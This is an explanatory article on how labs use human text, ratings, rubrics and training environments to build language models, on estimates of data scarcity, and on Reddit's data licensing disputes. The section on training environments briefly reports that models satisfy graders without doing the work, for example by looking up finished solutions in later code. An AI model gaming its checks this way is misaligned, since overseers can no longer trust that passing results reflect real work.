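# Human-generated data as a scarce input to AI, and who controls its supply

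## How human writing and judgment are used to build a language model

Human-generated data, or human data, is the text, demonstrations, ratings and records of activity that people produce and companies use to train or test artificial intelligence (AI) models. A large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, gets most of its knowledge and nearly all of its manner of responding from this material. Programmers write a procedure that adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until its output resembles the examples or receives a high score. They do not write down what the model should know. People have to write the examples, and they have to either score the output themselves or build a system that does.

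The companies that train the leading general-purpose models, usually called labs, long kept quiet about where they got their training data. The European Union's AI Act now requires them to publish a short summary of their sources. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists a public archive of web pages, the company's own web crawling, non-public material from partners, users' conversations, work by vendors and hired professionals, and synthetic data, meaning text that other models generated. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists much the same sources. Neither company gives proportions, and for the amount of text both only tick the top box on the form, "more than 10 trillion" tokens. The more exact figures below therefore come from developers who publish more and from older papers.

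A lab builds a model in stages that need different things from people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the first stage, pretraining, as needing large amounts of data and computing power, and the later stages, together called post-training, as "highly labour-intensive".

### Pretraining on web pages, books and code

A token is the unit of text a model processes, on average about three quarters of an English word. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then slightly adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over trillions of repetitions, the model learns grammar, facts, programming languages and some habits of reasoning, because all of these help it predict the next token.

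The research institute Ai2 published a detailed recipe for its model in *Olmo 3* (2025), including the share of each data source. The pretraining mix holds 5.93 trillion tokens, or about 4.4 trillion words. Web pages from Common Crawl, a free archive of snapshots of the web, make up 76.1% of it. Academic PDFs contribute 13.6% and program code from the hosting site GitHub 6.9%. Most of the rest is mathematical writing. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together contribute 0.04%. The mix has no separate category for ordinary books. Anthropic states in its summary that part of its corpus comes from "acquired physical texts", which suggests that it does use them.

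Ai2's team started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept about 3.15 billion, roughly one in eighty, for its training mix. It first removed spam, adult sites, very short pages and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents. Deleting duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. A small program then scored the remaining documents for quality, and the team drew more heavily on those with higher scores. Other labs train on more data, including the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which reports a corpus of over 32 trillion tokens in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

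The producers at this stage are effectively everyone who has published on the open web. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that a minority of active users writes most of the web's content, and that this minority tends to be rich and Western. They add that many of the people whose writing ends up in training data never agreed to its use or even knew about it.

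The power to withhold text from a website mostly lies with the site's owner, not the people who wrote the text. The owner can publish a file named robots.txt, which tells crawlers (programs that visit pages automatically and copy them) which pages to avoid. The file is a request and doesn't block access. OpenAI states that its crawler is designed to respect it, and Anthropic says its crawler does so "where appropriate". Both also say they stay out of pages behind paywalls and captchas. People who comment on someone else's site can't edit its robots.txt file. Adding a new block also doesn't remove copies that an archive made earlier, although OpenAI says it also applies these signals, where it can find them, to the public datasets it downloads.

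### Example answers and preference data

A model that has only been pretrained continues the text it is given. It may well follow a question with more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training makes it answer the question instead.

OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is the classic account of how human writing and judgment are used to build a language model. It describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data vendor Scale AI. For about 13,000 prompts, contractors wrote the answer a good assistant would give, and OpenAI trained the model further on these examples. Contractors made up some of the prompts themselves. Others came from customers who had tried earlier versions in OpenAI's web interface, where OpenAI repeatedly notified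 them that their data could be used for training.

Picking the better of two answers takes less time than writing a good one, so the contractors also ranked the model's answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each marked with the better answer, and such records are called preference data.

OpenAI used them to fit a reward model, a second model that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The scores take their meaning from a standard formula for paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

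P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. The probability depends only on the gap, so adding ten to every score would not change it. The fitting procedure gives each human choice a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to that choice. With a one-point gap, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeller chose the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the labeller chose the other. The procedure adjusts the scores to make the total penalty as low as it can.

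After that, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) shifts the weights towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model that learned from the written examples. OpenAI ran this step on 31,000 prompts with no human labels. A few tens of thousands of ranking tasks therefore set the standard for every answer the model gives afterwards, so it matters a good deal who did them.

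Much preference data is used for alignment, the part of post-training meant to make a model follow its developers' and users' intentions and act well. Ziems and colleagues find that many of these preference judgments come from very small pools of annotators. Peking University, for example, hired 28 for one widely known safety dataset. Ziems and colleagues also note that many of these datasets take the Bradley-Terry model for granted. This is a substantive assumption because the formula gives each answer one score, as though all raters shared the same taste and differed only by chance. OpenAI's own labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

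A lab can usually replace a rater who stops working, so individual raters have little power to withhold data. That power belongs to the vendor that recruited and trained the team, or to the lab that keeps the finished files.

### Rubrics and training environments

Comparisons work well when an ordinary reader can tell a good answer from a bad one, but less well for a tax opinion or a treatment plan. For these, labs increasingly use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, often written by an expert. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the score is calculated. A model reads the answer and marks each criterion as met or not. The score is the total weight of the desirable criteria the answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, divided by the sum of all the weights, so it falls between 0 and 1.

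Suppose a doctor writes a rubric for a question about a medicine. The rubric gives 5 points for the correct dose, 3 for saying when to seek help, and 2 for not inventing a source. An answer that gives the correct dose and invents no source, but doesn't say when to seek help, scores (5 + 0 + 2) / 10, or 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) shows that an arithmetic problem with one right answer is the simplest case of this scheme, because its rubric has a single criterion that a program can check. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to fields without such automatic checks.

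Rubrics can also reduce the human labour a lab needs. DeepSeek dropped the conventional reward model for its V4 series because such models require extensive human annotation. The model being trained now grades answers against rubrics itself, and the developers say a "minimal set" of human annotations is enough.

To train models on work that takes many steps, labs build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises and a program scores the result. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in this trade for the research group Epoch AI, describe an environment based on a copy of Excel. The model might have to build a table of revenue by region from raw data, and the program compares that table with a reference solution. Several interviewees put the price at roughly $200 to $2,000 per task. The simulated software costs extra. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis,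 a replica of a website often costs about $20,000, and OpenAI has bought hundreds.

Much of the human effort goes into setting the difficulty of tasks and checking them. The model learns nothing from a task if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, so several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3% at the start. Models also find ways to satisfy a grader without doing the work, such as looking up the finished solution in a later version of the code, and the builders have to fix these loopholes one at a time. One founder told Barber and Denain that managing experts and controlling quality was harder than finding them.

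Start-ups, data vendors and the labs' own staff build most environments, sometimes with the companies whose software the environments imitate. Those companies know their products best, but they can refuse to cooperate. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its site and sued the AI company Perplexity over a shopping tool.

### Interaction logs

Once a model is on sale, its users produce data by using it. Their stored conversations, edits, clicks and ratings, called interaction logs, record what people actually ask for and where an answer failed and the user had to try again. A contractor inventing prompts can only guess at these things.

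OpenAI may train its models on individuals' interactions with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic lists as training data the chats and coding sessions of users who allow it, feedback users send through the buttons under an answer, and its own employees' use of unreleased models. Neither company gives a quantity. Users can withhold this data where the product offers a setting for it. The company that runs the product can withhold it from everyone else, and rivals cannot crawl it.

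### Some economics of data

Text is what economists call a nonrival good, meaning that one party's use of it leaves just as much for others. Common Crawl, for example, appears in OpenAI's summary, in Anthropic's and in the recipe for Olmo 3, and none of these uses left less of it for the others. An expert's time, however, is rival. When a cardiologist spends an hour writing rubrics for one lab, no other lab can have that hour, even though every lab could use the finished rubric.

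A nonrival good earns money only if it is excludable, meaning that its owner can keep out people who do not pay. Owners can do this through law, contracts, technical barriers such as paywalls, or secrecy. Copyright law protects a novel, for example, within limits that courts are still working out for AI. A contract can give one buyer exclusive access, and two founders told Barber and Denain that environments sold exclusively to one lab cost four to five times as much as those open to several buyers. Secrecy is one reason labs build environments in-house, where competitors cannot see what the labs are training for.

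Secrecy also makes it hard for site owners to enforce any rights they have in their sites, because they cannot find out whether a lab copied them. The Irish research group AIAL found that no provider had named the specific websites it crawls, although the official template calls for them (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which came out a month later, again gives only categories such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories".

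Ziems and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers recovered names and phone numbers from a language model's training data. When a website sells its pages to a lab, anyone whose phone number appears on them bears the risk that it will be recovered, but neither the seller nor the buyer has to count that risk in the price. The risk is an externality, which is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside a deal.

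A buyer has market power if it accounts for so much of the demand that it can push the price down and sellers still have no better buyer. If a vendor sells four fifths of its chemistry tasks to one AI lab, the lab can ask for a discount and the vendor will probably grant it. A second large customer would help the vendor raise its prices more than better chemists would.

### Four meanings of control

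Arguments about who controls training data tend to conflate four kinds of control. The first is owning a right in the data. A novelist whose book is already in a thousand libraries cannot stop people from having copies, but her copyright lets her sue over what they do with them or sell permission. The second is holding the only copy. A newspaper whose archive never went online may not own the copyright in every old photograph, but others still need its permission to get access. The third is employing the people who make the data, as a vendor with a thousand lawyers on staff does. The fourth is owning the product in which the data arises, as OpenAI owns ChatGPT.

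These positions are worth different amounts to a lab. OpenAI says its partnerships may include access to non-public archives, and that it does not pursue partnerships solely to get publicly available data. Under that policy, OpenAI would not pay a publisher just for copies of articles that are already on the open web, even though the publisher has a legal right to them.

Several people can also control the same document. If a novelist pastes an unpublished chapter into a chatbot and asks for comments, she still owns the copyright, but the chatbot's owner now has a copy that no crawler could have reached. Whether the chapter is used for training may depend on a privacy setting she has never opened.

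## Whether human text and judgment are running out

People add text to the web much more slowly than labs have enlarged their training sets. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) estimated that the stock of text was growing by about 7% a year and the largest language datasets by more than 50%. If both trends held, the datasets would eventually be as large as the stock. The debate about scarcity is mostly about when that would happen and how much more labs can get out of text they already have.

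### Estimates of the stock

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, made two estimates of the supply of text. For text of any quality, they combined five rough models, one of which multiplies the number of internet users by the amount each writes, and got a range of 70 trillion to 70,000 trillion words. For high-quality text, they added up existing digitised books, scientific papers and public code, and assumed from the make-up of earlier datasets that these would form 30 to 50% of an ideal dataset. That gave about 9 trillion words, which they expected labs to use up before 2026.

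The 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) raised its estimate of the usable stock of text to about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The increase came mostly from two findings by other researchers. The first was that carefully filtered web pages are at least as good for training as books and papers. Because the web is far larger, this raised the estimate of high-quality text fivefold. The second was that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss, which raised the estimate by a further factor of two to five. Applied to the old figure of about 10 trillion tokens, the two adjustments give 100 to 250 trillion. The 300 trillion figure therefore counts a page four times if it is worth training on four times.

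Villalobos and colleagues estimated when AI training would use the full stock of human text. They projected the size of training sets from past growth and from the computing power they expected labs to have, and weighted the two projections equally. Their median estimate is 2028, with an 80% confidence interval of 2026 to 2032.

A larger stock of text would delay the date only slightly, because training sets are growing so quickly. Bengio and colleagues estimate that they grow by a factor of 2.5 a year, and at that rate a stock ten times as large would last only two and a half years longer. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that closed social media platforms hold about a quadrillion tokens and messaging apps about as many, and that using all of this private text would delay the bottleneck by about a year and a half. They doubt that any lab could do so, because training on private messages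 would be a grave violation of privacy and the text is split among rival companies.

Bengio and colleagues give a much smaller number in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They write that the public internet has about 10 trillion (10^13) tokens of high-quality text, and that models already train on datasets close to this limit. They give no derivation, and the paper they cite, the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, has an estimate thirty times higher. Their number most likely comes from Epoch's older estimate, which the 2024 version mentions only to explain why it was too low. It can still serve as a rough figure for text that passes a strict quality test, with each page counted once, but it is a poor guide to how much text a lab can train on.

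### How much text a training run needs

Researchers measure the computing that goes into a model in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations. Training takes about six of them for each token and each parameter (another word for a weight), so a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text needs

C = 6ND.

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that a fixed amount of computing goes furthest with about 20 tokens per parameter. Putting N = D/20 into the formula gives C = 6D²/20, and therefore

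D = √(20C/6).

If C is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the level that the largest training runs had probably passed by early 2026, the model has about 2 trillion parameters and D is about 41 trillion tokens. That amount of text is four times the Safety Report's figure for high-quality text and about a seventh of Epoch's. Because D grows with the square root of C, a hundred times more computing requires only ten times more text. At 5 × 10^28 FLOP, where projected demand meets the projected stock in Epoch's 2024 paper, the formula gives about 410 trillion tokens.

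Labs often use more text than the rule suggests. A smaller model costs less to run for customers, so a lab can save money by building one and training it for longer, which is called over-training. With 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, the same 5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model of 0.9 trillion parameters on 91 trillion tokens. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that over-training fivefold, as in this example, brings the date forward to 2027, and that over-training 100-fold would have brought it to 2025. Meta over-trained the larger version of its Llama 3 model about tenfold.

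Sparse models can push demand up further. They use only some of their parameters for each token, so each token takes less computing to process. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, has 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time, and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Counting only active parameters, that took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the rule for ordinary models, that amount of computing would go with 2.6 trillion tokens, so the sparse model used nearly six times as much text. At the same ratio, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would need about 230 trillion tokens. Developers don't have to keep that ratio, but the example shows that the amount of text needed depends heavily on the model's design.

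A lab with a fixed amount of text can also improve its model by making it larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in computing before it stops helping. Running out of new text would therefore slow progress in pretraining well before stopping it.

### What developers have reported since

Llama 3 used 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year, a comparable one would have reached about 94 trillion by 2026. The published figures are much lower: 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026), about 20 trillion in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), 22 trillion for most of the K2-Horizon models, and over 32 trillion for DeepSeek. Developers who publish their figures have fallen behind the trend, though this could also be because they now put more of their computing into post-training. OpenAI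 and Anthropic give no exact figures, so outsiders cannot check the forecast for the largest models.

The composition of the training sets is more informative than their size. About 10 trillion of K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens are synthetic, and roughly 12 trillion come from other sources. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the shortage more directly. Laguna's developers had about 27 trillion distinct tokens, some of them synthetic. They filtered strictly for the first of their two models and found that this made them repeat the best subsets too often. They then relaxed the web filter and had models rewrite more text. They had run short of high-quality text while much ordinary text was still unused.

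Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) write in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* that labs have already exhausted the high-quality public text, but they cite other work for this claim and do not test it. The supply that labs can legally or practically reach may be smaller than any of these estimates, since more and more sites prohibit crawling.

### Using the same text again

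The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. Chudnovsky and colleagues credit Muennighoff and colleagues with the standard result, from 2023, that repeating a whole dataset up to about four times works almost as well as using new text. Epoch's larger estimate of the stock of text relies partly on this result.

Beyond that point, repetition can do harm. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models of 300 million parameters repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. Their error on unseen text fell at first, then rose because the models were memorising the training text. Muennighoff and colleagues' formula allows extra passes to become worthless but not harmful, and they had left out most of the runs in which this kind of memorisation occurred. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) adds a penalty for memorisation to the formula.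 The resulting advice is to enlarge the model and stop repeating data past a certain amount of computing. The tests went up to a billion parameters and 16 passes, and it is not known whether the numbers hold for commercial models.

Chudnovsky and colleagues looked at a more common situation, in which most of the text is new and some is repeated many times. In all their runs, 90% of the tokens were new and the other 10% came from a pool of repeated documents. They varied only the size of the pool. For their largest model, with 344 million parameters and about 6.9 billion training tokens, the worst case was a pool of about 4.5 million tokens repeated about 155 times. The model then did no better than one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute.

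A larger pool repeated a few times did less damage, and a tiny pool repeated thousands of times generally did too. A simple statistical model trained on duplicated data showed the same pattern, which suggests that it has little to do with language. A learner of limited capacity trades accuracy on the repeated examples against accuracy on everything else, and this trade-off is worst with a medium-sized pool. The share of computing wasted also grew with model size, from 19% for a model of 34 million parameters to 33% for the largest. These are very small models, and the conversion from error to computing is based on six training runs. Chudnovsky and colleagues trust the shape of the curve more than the percentages.

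### Rewriting web text

Ordinary filtering throws away most web text. In *RePro*, Yu and Xiong (2026) tried to make some of the discarded text usable by rewriting it. They used reinforcement learning to train a one-billion-parameter model to rephrase web pages, with one reward for better writing and others for keeping the original's meaning, structure and approximate length.

From a pool of 72 billion tokens, they trained one set of models on the best 7.2 billion tokens of original text and another on the same text plus 7.2 billion rewritten tokens. They scored both on 22 tests, with 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Rewriting raised the score of a model with 400 million parameters from 0.190 to 0.217. Adding 7.2 billion more tokens of original text from further down the quality ranking did not help (0.189), so the gain came from the rewriting and not from the extra quantity. The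 relative gain shrank as the models grew, from 14.5% at 400 million parameters to about 4% at 1.4 billion and 3.7% at 2.8 billion.

Yu and Xiong (2026) went further in a second paper, *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, giving models only a tenth of the text the 20-to-1 rule calls for. Their system, SynPro, rephrases each document and turns it into other forms, such as questions with answers. Whenever the model stops improving during training, SynPro adjusts its rewriting towards content the model has not yet learned.

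They measured the benefit in effective tokens, the amount of new text that would have produced the same test results in a single pass. With 0.8 billion tokens available, a 400-million-parameter model reached 6.6 billion effective tokens by plain repetition and 34.1 billion with SynPro, 5.2 times as many. The factor was 3.7 for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and 3.4 for one with 2 billion. With SynPro, both larger models did slightly better than models trained for just as long on entirely new text.

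That last result calls for some caution, because the rewriting model had learned from a far larger body of human text and some of that knowledge could have slipped into the new versions. To reduce this risk, Yu and Xiong trained the model with a reward for faithfulness to the source, which raised the share of faithful question-and-answer versions from 35% to 96%. They also acknowledge that the comparison with new text is not like for like. Even so, the experiments are good evidence that labs could have got more out of their existing text.

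### Synthetic text and model collapse

A model can also write new documents instead of rephrasing old ones, and at the rate reported for 2024, quantity is no longer the problem. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models alone were then producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year.

The main worry is model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models become steadily more uniform and less accurate. Shumailov and colleagues demonstrated it in *Nature* in 2024. One cause is that rare expressions can disappear by chance. Suppose an expression appears in one sentence out of 10,000, and a model that has learned this rate perfectly writes 10,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the expression is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. In that case, the successor won't learn it or produce it for later models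 to learn from. Over many generations, unusual language disappears first, and errors accumulate.

The usual reply is that labs can keep their human text. If the original 10,000 sentences stay in every training set, the rare expression can become rarer as synthetic text is added, but it cannot vanish. Villalobos and colleagues cite several experiments in which mixing human and synthetic text reduced the problem "to some extent". SynPro also always keeps the original documents, and Yu and Xiong found that its output was nearly as varied as the originals. Collapse is therefore mostly a danger for developers who replace human text instead of adding to it. The need to keep human text also gives lasting value to archives that predate chatbots, because nobody has to filter synthetic text out of them.

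*K2-Horizon* names lack of variety as the main difficulty with trillions of synthetic tokens. Most of the mathematical solutions in its synthetic text were not checked, and the code was not run, because strict checking would have discarded many tokens and made the rest more alike. Correctness apparently matters less in pretraining than one would expect. The paper also reports that synthetic mathematics and question-and-answer text helped small models quickly and then stopped helping, while ordinary web text became more useful as models grew. If this holds generally, experiments on small models overstate how well synthetic text can replace human writing.

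In one such experiment, *It's All Training* (2026), researchers trained small models entirely on synthetic text generated from sources such as Wikipedia. The models did better on a test of factual accuracy than others of their size trained on 10 to 140 times as many tokens. When asked about people and things outside those sources, the largest model declined to answer in 67% of cases, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web pages. Declining was sensible, but it also means the model contained little information beyond what a fairly small number of volunteer editors had written down.

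### Learning from other companies' models

The best synthetic text often comes from the strongest model, which may belong to a competitor. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker one to imitate them. This is cheap because the stronger model's owner has already paid for the example answers, ratings and rubrics used to train it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to develop competing models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats terms of use, along with copyright, as a risk of synthetic data. Like the websites they crawl, the labs have made valuable text available to the public and want to decide who may train on it. Their advantage is that customers need an account and must accept the terms, but a contract does little about answers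 that a customer later posts on a public page.

Openly released data is a way around this. About 70% of *Motif 3*'s pretraining text came from collections published by NVIDIA. Unlike companies that sell access to models, NVIDIA makes its money from chips, which gives it a reason to give data away. Motif's developers still depend on NVIDIA's choices about what to collect and how to filter it.

### The cost of having people write it

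If text is scarce, a lab could in principle pay people to write more. Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would have cost to produce the training text of 64 models released between 2016 and 2024. They deliberately kept the estimate low by assuming that writers type 30 words a minute without pausing to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median of the minimum wages in 167 countries. At those rates, a 70,000-word novel would cost about $150.

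At these rates, a trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion, and the 41 trillion tokens in the example above, or about 31 trillion words, would cost about $66 billion. Bengio and colleagues expect the computing for each training run of the next generation of models to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. For the models that Kandpal and Raffel studied, the text would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training, and for DeepSeek-V3 about 6,000 times as much. At three of the ten companies they examined, the text would have cost more than the company's annual revenue.

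Kandpal and Raffel use estimates of what training text would cost to write to argue that labs owe a great deal to the people who wrote it. Their estimate of the labour involved is convincing and, if anything, too low. Their method values the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at $85,560, but its publisher spent $32 million on the fifteenth edition.

The cost of writing the web's text is a poor guide to what a lab would pay for it, because the text already exists and people wrote it for other reasons. A lab deciding whether to buy a particular archive will consider how much worse its model would be without it, and compare the price with the cost of rewriting or repeating other text. Leaving out any one archive would probably make hardly any difference in most cases, even though the model would be worthless if it had none of them. Individual writers are therefore in a weak position when they bargain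 alone.

Villalobos and colleagues also conclude that paying large numbers of people to write text for general pretraining makes no economic sense. Ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. Paying for text makes more sense when a lab needs a small amount of a particular kind, and most of the text labs pay people to write is for post-training.

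### Substitutes for human judgment

Human judgment does not run out the way text does, because people can always compare two more answers. The limits are their time, what they charge and whether they know enough to tell which answer is better. Labs have found several ways to need less human judgment.

One option is to let a model, rather than people, compare answers. Villalobos and colleagues mention work by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, who in 2022 gave a model a written list of principles, called a constitution. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to these principles. A model then chose the less harmful of two answers, and these choices replaced human labels for harmlessness. People still judged which answers were more helpful.

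This removes the repetitive work, but someone has to write the principles first. The judging model also learned what a word like "harmful" means from human text, and usually from earlier human ratings. People do less work and do it earlier, but each hour matters more, because a badly worded principle affects every comparison that uses it, while a contractor who misjudges one pair of answers spoils only one record among tens of thousands.

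Researchers also have to check that the judge is right, and they may leave people out of that step too. To decide whether SynPro's question-and-answer texts were faithful to their sources, Yu and Xiong trained a small model on 10,000 labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The model reached 95% accuracy in validation. If Gemini also supplied the validation labels, as seems likely, that figure measures agreement with Gemini and would not reveal Gemini's consistent mistakes. Yu and Xiong also counted how many names from the source survived in the new text, and the results were consistent with the model's judgments.

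In mathematics and programming, a program can often replace the human judge by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. A model can then learn from millions of its own attempts. Villalobos and colleagues give the example of AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained on games it played against itself, so people had to supply little more than the rules. Few useful tasks are that simple to specify. For most, people still have to choose the problems, work out the solutions or write the tests, and close the loopholes that models find in training environments. Once they have done so, the same test can score any number of attempts without further human work.

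Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about how far the skills learned this way carry over to fields without such tests. They describe training models to verify answers in those fields as largely theoretical. DeepSeek's use of rubrics, described earlier, is already a practical step toward this.

Rubrics save a great deal of time but shift the remaining work to experts. Suppose a tax lawyer needs two hours to write a rubric for one question, and the model produces 400 answers to that question during training. Grading the answers by hand at six minutes each would take 40 hours, so the rubric saves 95% of the work. But writing it requires knowledge of tax law, which ordinary raters like the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT don't have. This helps explain why labs still spend heavily on experts, often through data vendors such as Mercor, even as they automate the scoring.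 A rubric also stops being useful once every answer meets every criterion, and the lawyer then has to come up with a harder question.

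## How Reddit and Stack Overflow sell what their users write

Labs pay experts for small amounts of specialised text, but they also buy text that volunteers wrote for free. Reddit is a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, whose members vote posts and comments up or down. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers. For years, both companies let almost anyone copy this material. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT came out, both announced that AI developers would have to pay for it. Reddit's revenue has grown quickly since then, while the number of new questions on Stack Overflow has fallen almost to zero.

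### Reddit's licences

Until 2023, outside programmers could read Reddit for free through its API, which lets one program request data from another. When Reddit announced charges for heavy use, its chief executive, Steve Huffman, told *The New York Times* that Reddit's archive was valuable and that he saw no need to give it to some of the world's largest companies for free.

The new price, $0.24 per 1,000 requests, also affected people who were not training AI models. Christian Selig, who made a popular app for reading Reddit called Apollo, calculated that its 7 billion requests a month would cost him about $1.7 million a month, or $20 million a year, and he closed the app. In June 2023 the volunteer moderators of more than 8,000 subreddits made them private in protest, most of them for two days. This hid the posts from readers, but Reddit still had them. Reddit kept its prices and told moderators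 who kept their subreddits closed that it could replace them.

Reddit disclosed in the prospectus for its 2024 stock market listing that it had signed data licences totalling $203 million, with terms of two to three years. Asianet Newsable reports that Google's agreement, from February 2024, is worth about $60 million a year and OpenAI's, from that May, an estimated $70 million. Both buyers get continuing access to Reddit's Data API, which delivers new posts as people write them. Each comment comes with its score and a pointer to the post it answers, so the buyer doesn't have to work these out from a web page.

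The agreements combine a training licence, which lets a lab train its models on the posts, with an access licence, which lets it fetch posts and show them when a user asks a question. The access licence keeps its value for longer. A lab that already has an old copy of Reddit may not need much more of it for training, but it can't use a copy from 2022 to answer a question about a phone released last week.

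Reddit reports its licensing income only as part of "other revenue", which also includes what users pay for subscriptions and similar products. Reddit (2025) reported other revenue of $36 million in the third quarter of 2025, out of $585 million in total. It was still about $36 million in the next quarter. It reached $43 million in the second quarter of 2026 and $48 million in the third, out of $895 million in total, according to *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall* (Rijo, 2026). Other revenue fell from 6.2% to 5.4% of total revenue over the year because advertising grew faster.

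Asianet Newsable attributes about $140 million of Reddit's 2025 revenue to the Google and OpenAI deals. That is nearly all of Reddit's "other" revenue, which was $36 million a quarter, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit.

### The dispute with Google

Google buys data from Reddit, and many of Reddit's readers arrive through Google. Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode search features now answer questions on the results page, so fewer people click through to the sites that supplied the answers. Reddit's CEO, Huffman, says AI Mode "does not drive traffic" (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*).

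Reddit wanted different terms well before the contract ran out. *Reddit Reportedly Seeks New Deal With Google For AI Content* (Kumaresan, 2025) cites a September 2025 Bloomberg report that Reddit was seeking a part in Google's future AI training and search features. Bloomberg also reported that Reddit was considering dynamic pricing, under which it would earn more as its posts became more important to AI answers.

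In July 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Reddit had discussed internally whether to end Google's access for AI training. Reddit's shares fell 9% that day. The contract was due to end soon, and the two companies were still discussing a renewal, according to Quartz (2026). Google replied that its AI features help publishers find larger audiences, according to International Business Times' *Reddit Is Reportedly Not Renewing an AI Deal With Google* (2026). Neither company appears to have since announced a renewal or an end to the deal.

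Google's licence fee is a small part of what Reddit has at stake. Reddit earned $847 million from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, or about $9.2 million a day, so the $60 million Google pays each year is less than a week of advertising revenue. If Google's summaries reduce that revenue by 2%, Reddit loses more than Google pays it. But if Reddit cut Google off completely, it would lose the readers Google still sends.

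In October Reddit warned that its daily visitors, about 130 million, could fall by a low-double-digit percentage before the end of the year. It also announced that it would test requiring people to log in, starting outside the United States (Bell, 2026, *Reddit will force users to log in*). Its shares fell 29% the next day, even though revenue had beaten expectations (ykevinzhang, 2026, *Reddit, AI, and the Era of Data Silos*).

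A login requirement affects most of Reddit's audience. In the second quarter, 77.7 million of its 130.3 million daily visitors were logged out, according to *Reddit plans to make logins the norm after 20 years* (Rijo, 2026). Logged-out visitors matter less to Reddit's income, because people who log in and use the app bring in more than 80% of what it earns from its audience. The company also wants to stop AI developers from automatically copying its pages. But Huffman would still like people who arrive from a search engine to see the post they clicked on, and scrapers may be able to reach posts the same way.

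### Suing without owning the copyright

Under Reddit's user agreement, people own what they post. Reddit gets a permanent, royalty-free licence that it can pass on to others (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit faces antitrust counterclaims over $60m Google-only crawler deal*). The licence lets Reddit sell the posts to Google, but it is non-exclusive, and US law allows only the owner of a copyright or the holder of an exclusive licence to sue for infringement. Reddit therefore needs other legal grounds to sue someone for copying the posts.

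Reddit sued Anthropic in a San Francisco state court on June 4, 2025, for allegedly scraping posts to train Claude. It made five claims. The first is breach of contract, since Reddit's user agreement forbids commercial scraping. The second is trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone else's movable property, here Reddit's servers. The third is unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to pay for. The fourth is tortious interference, which means interfering with someone else's contract, here Reddit's privacy promises to its users. The fifth is unfair competition. Reddit alleges that Anthropic's crawlers returned more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had blocked them. Anthropic disputes the claims.

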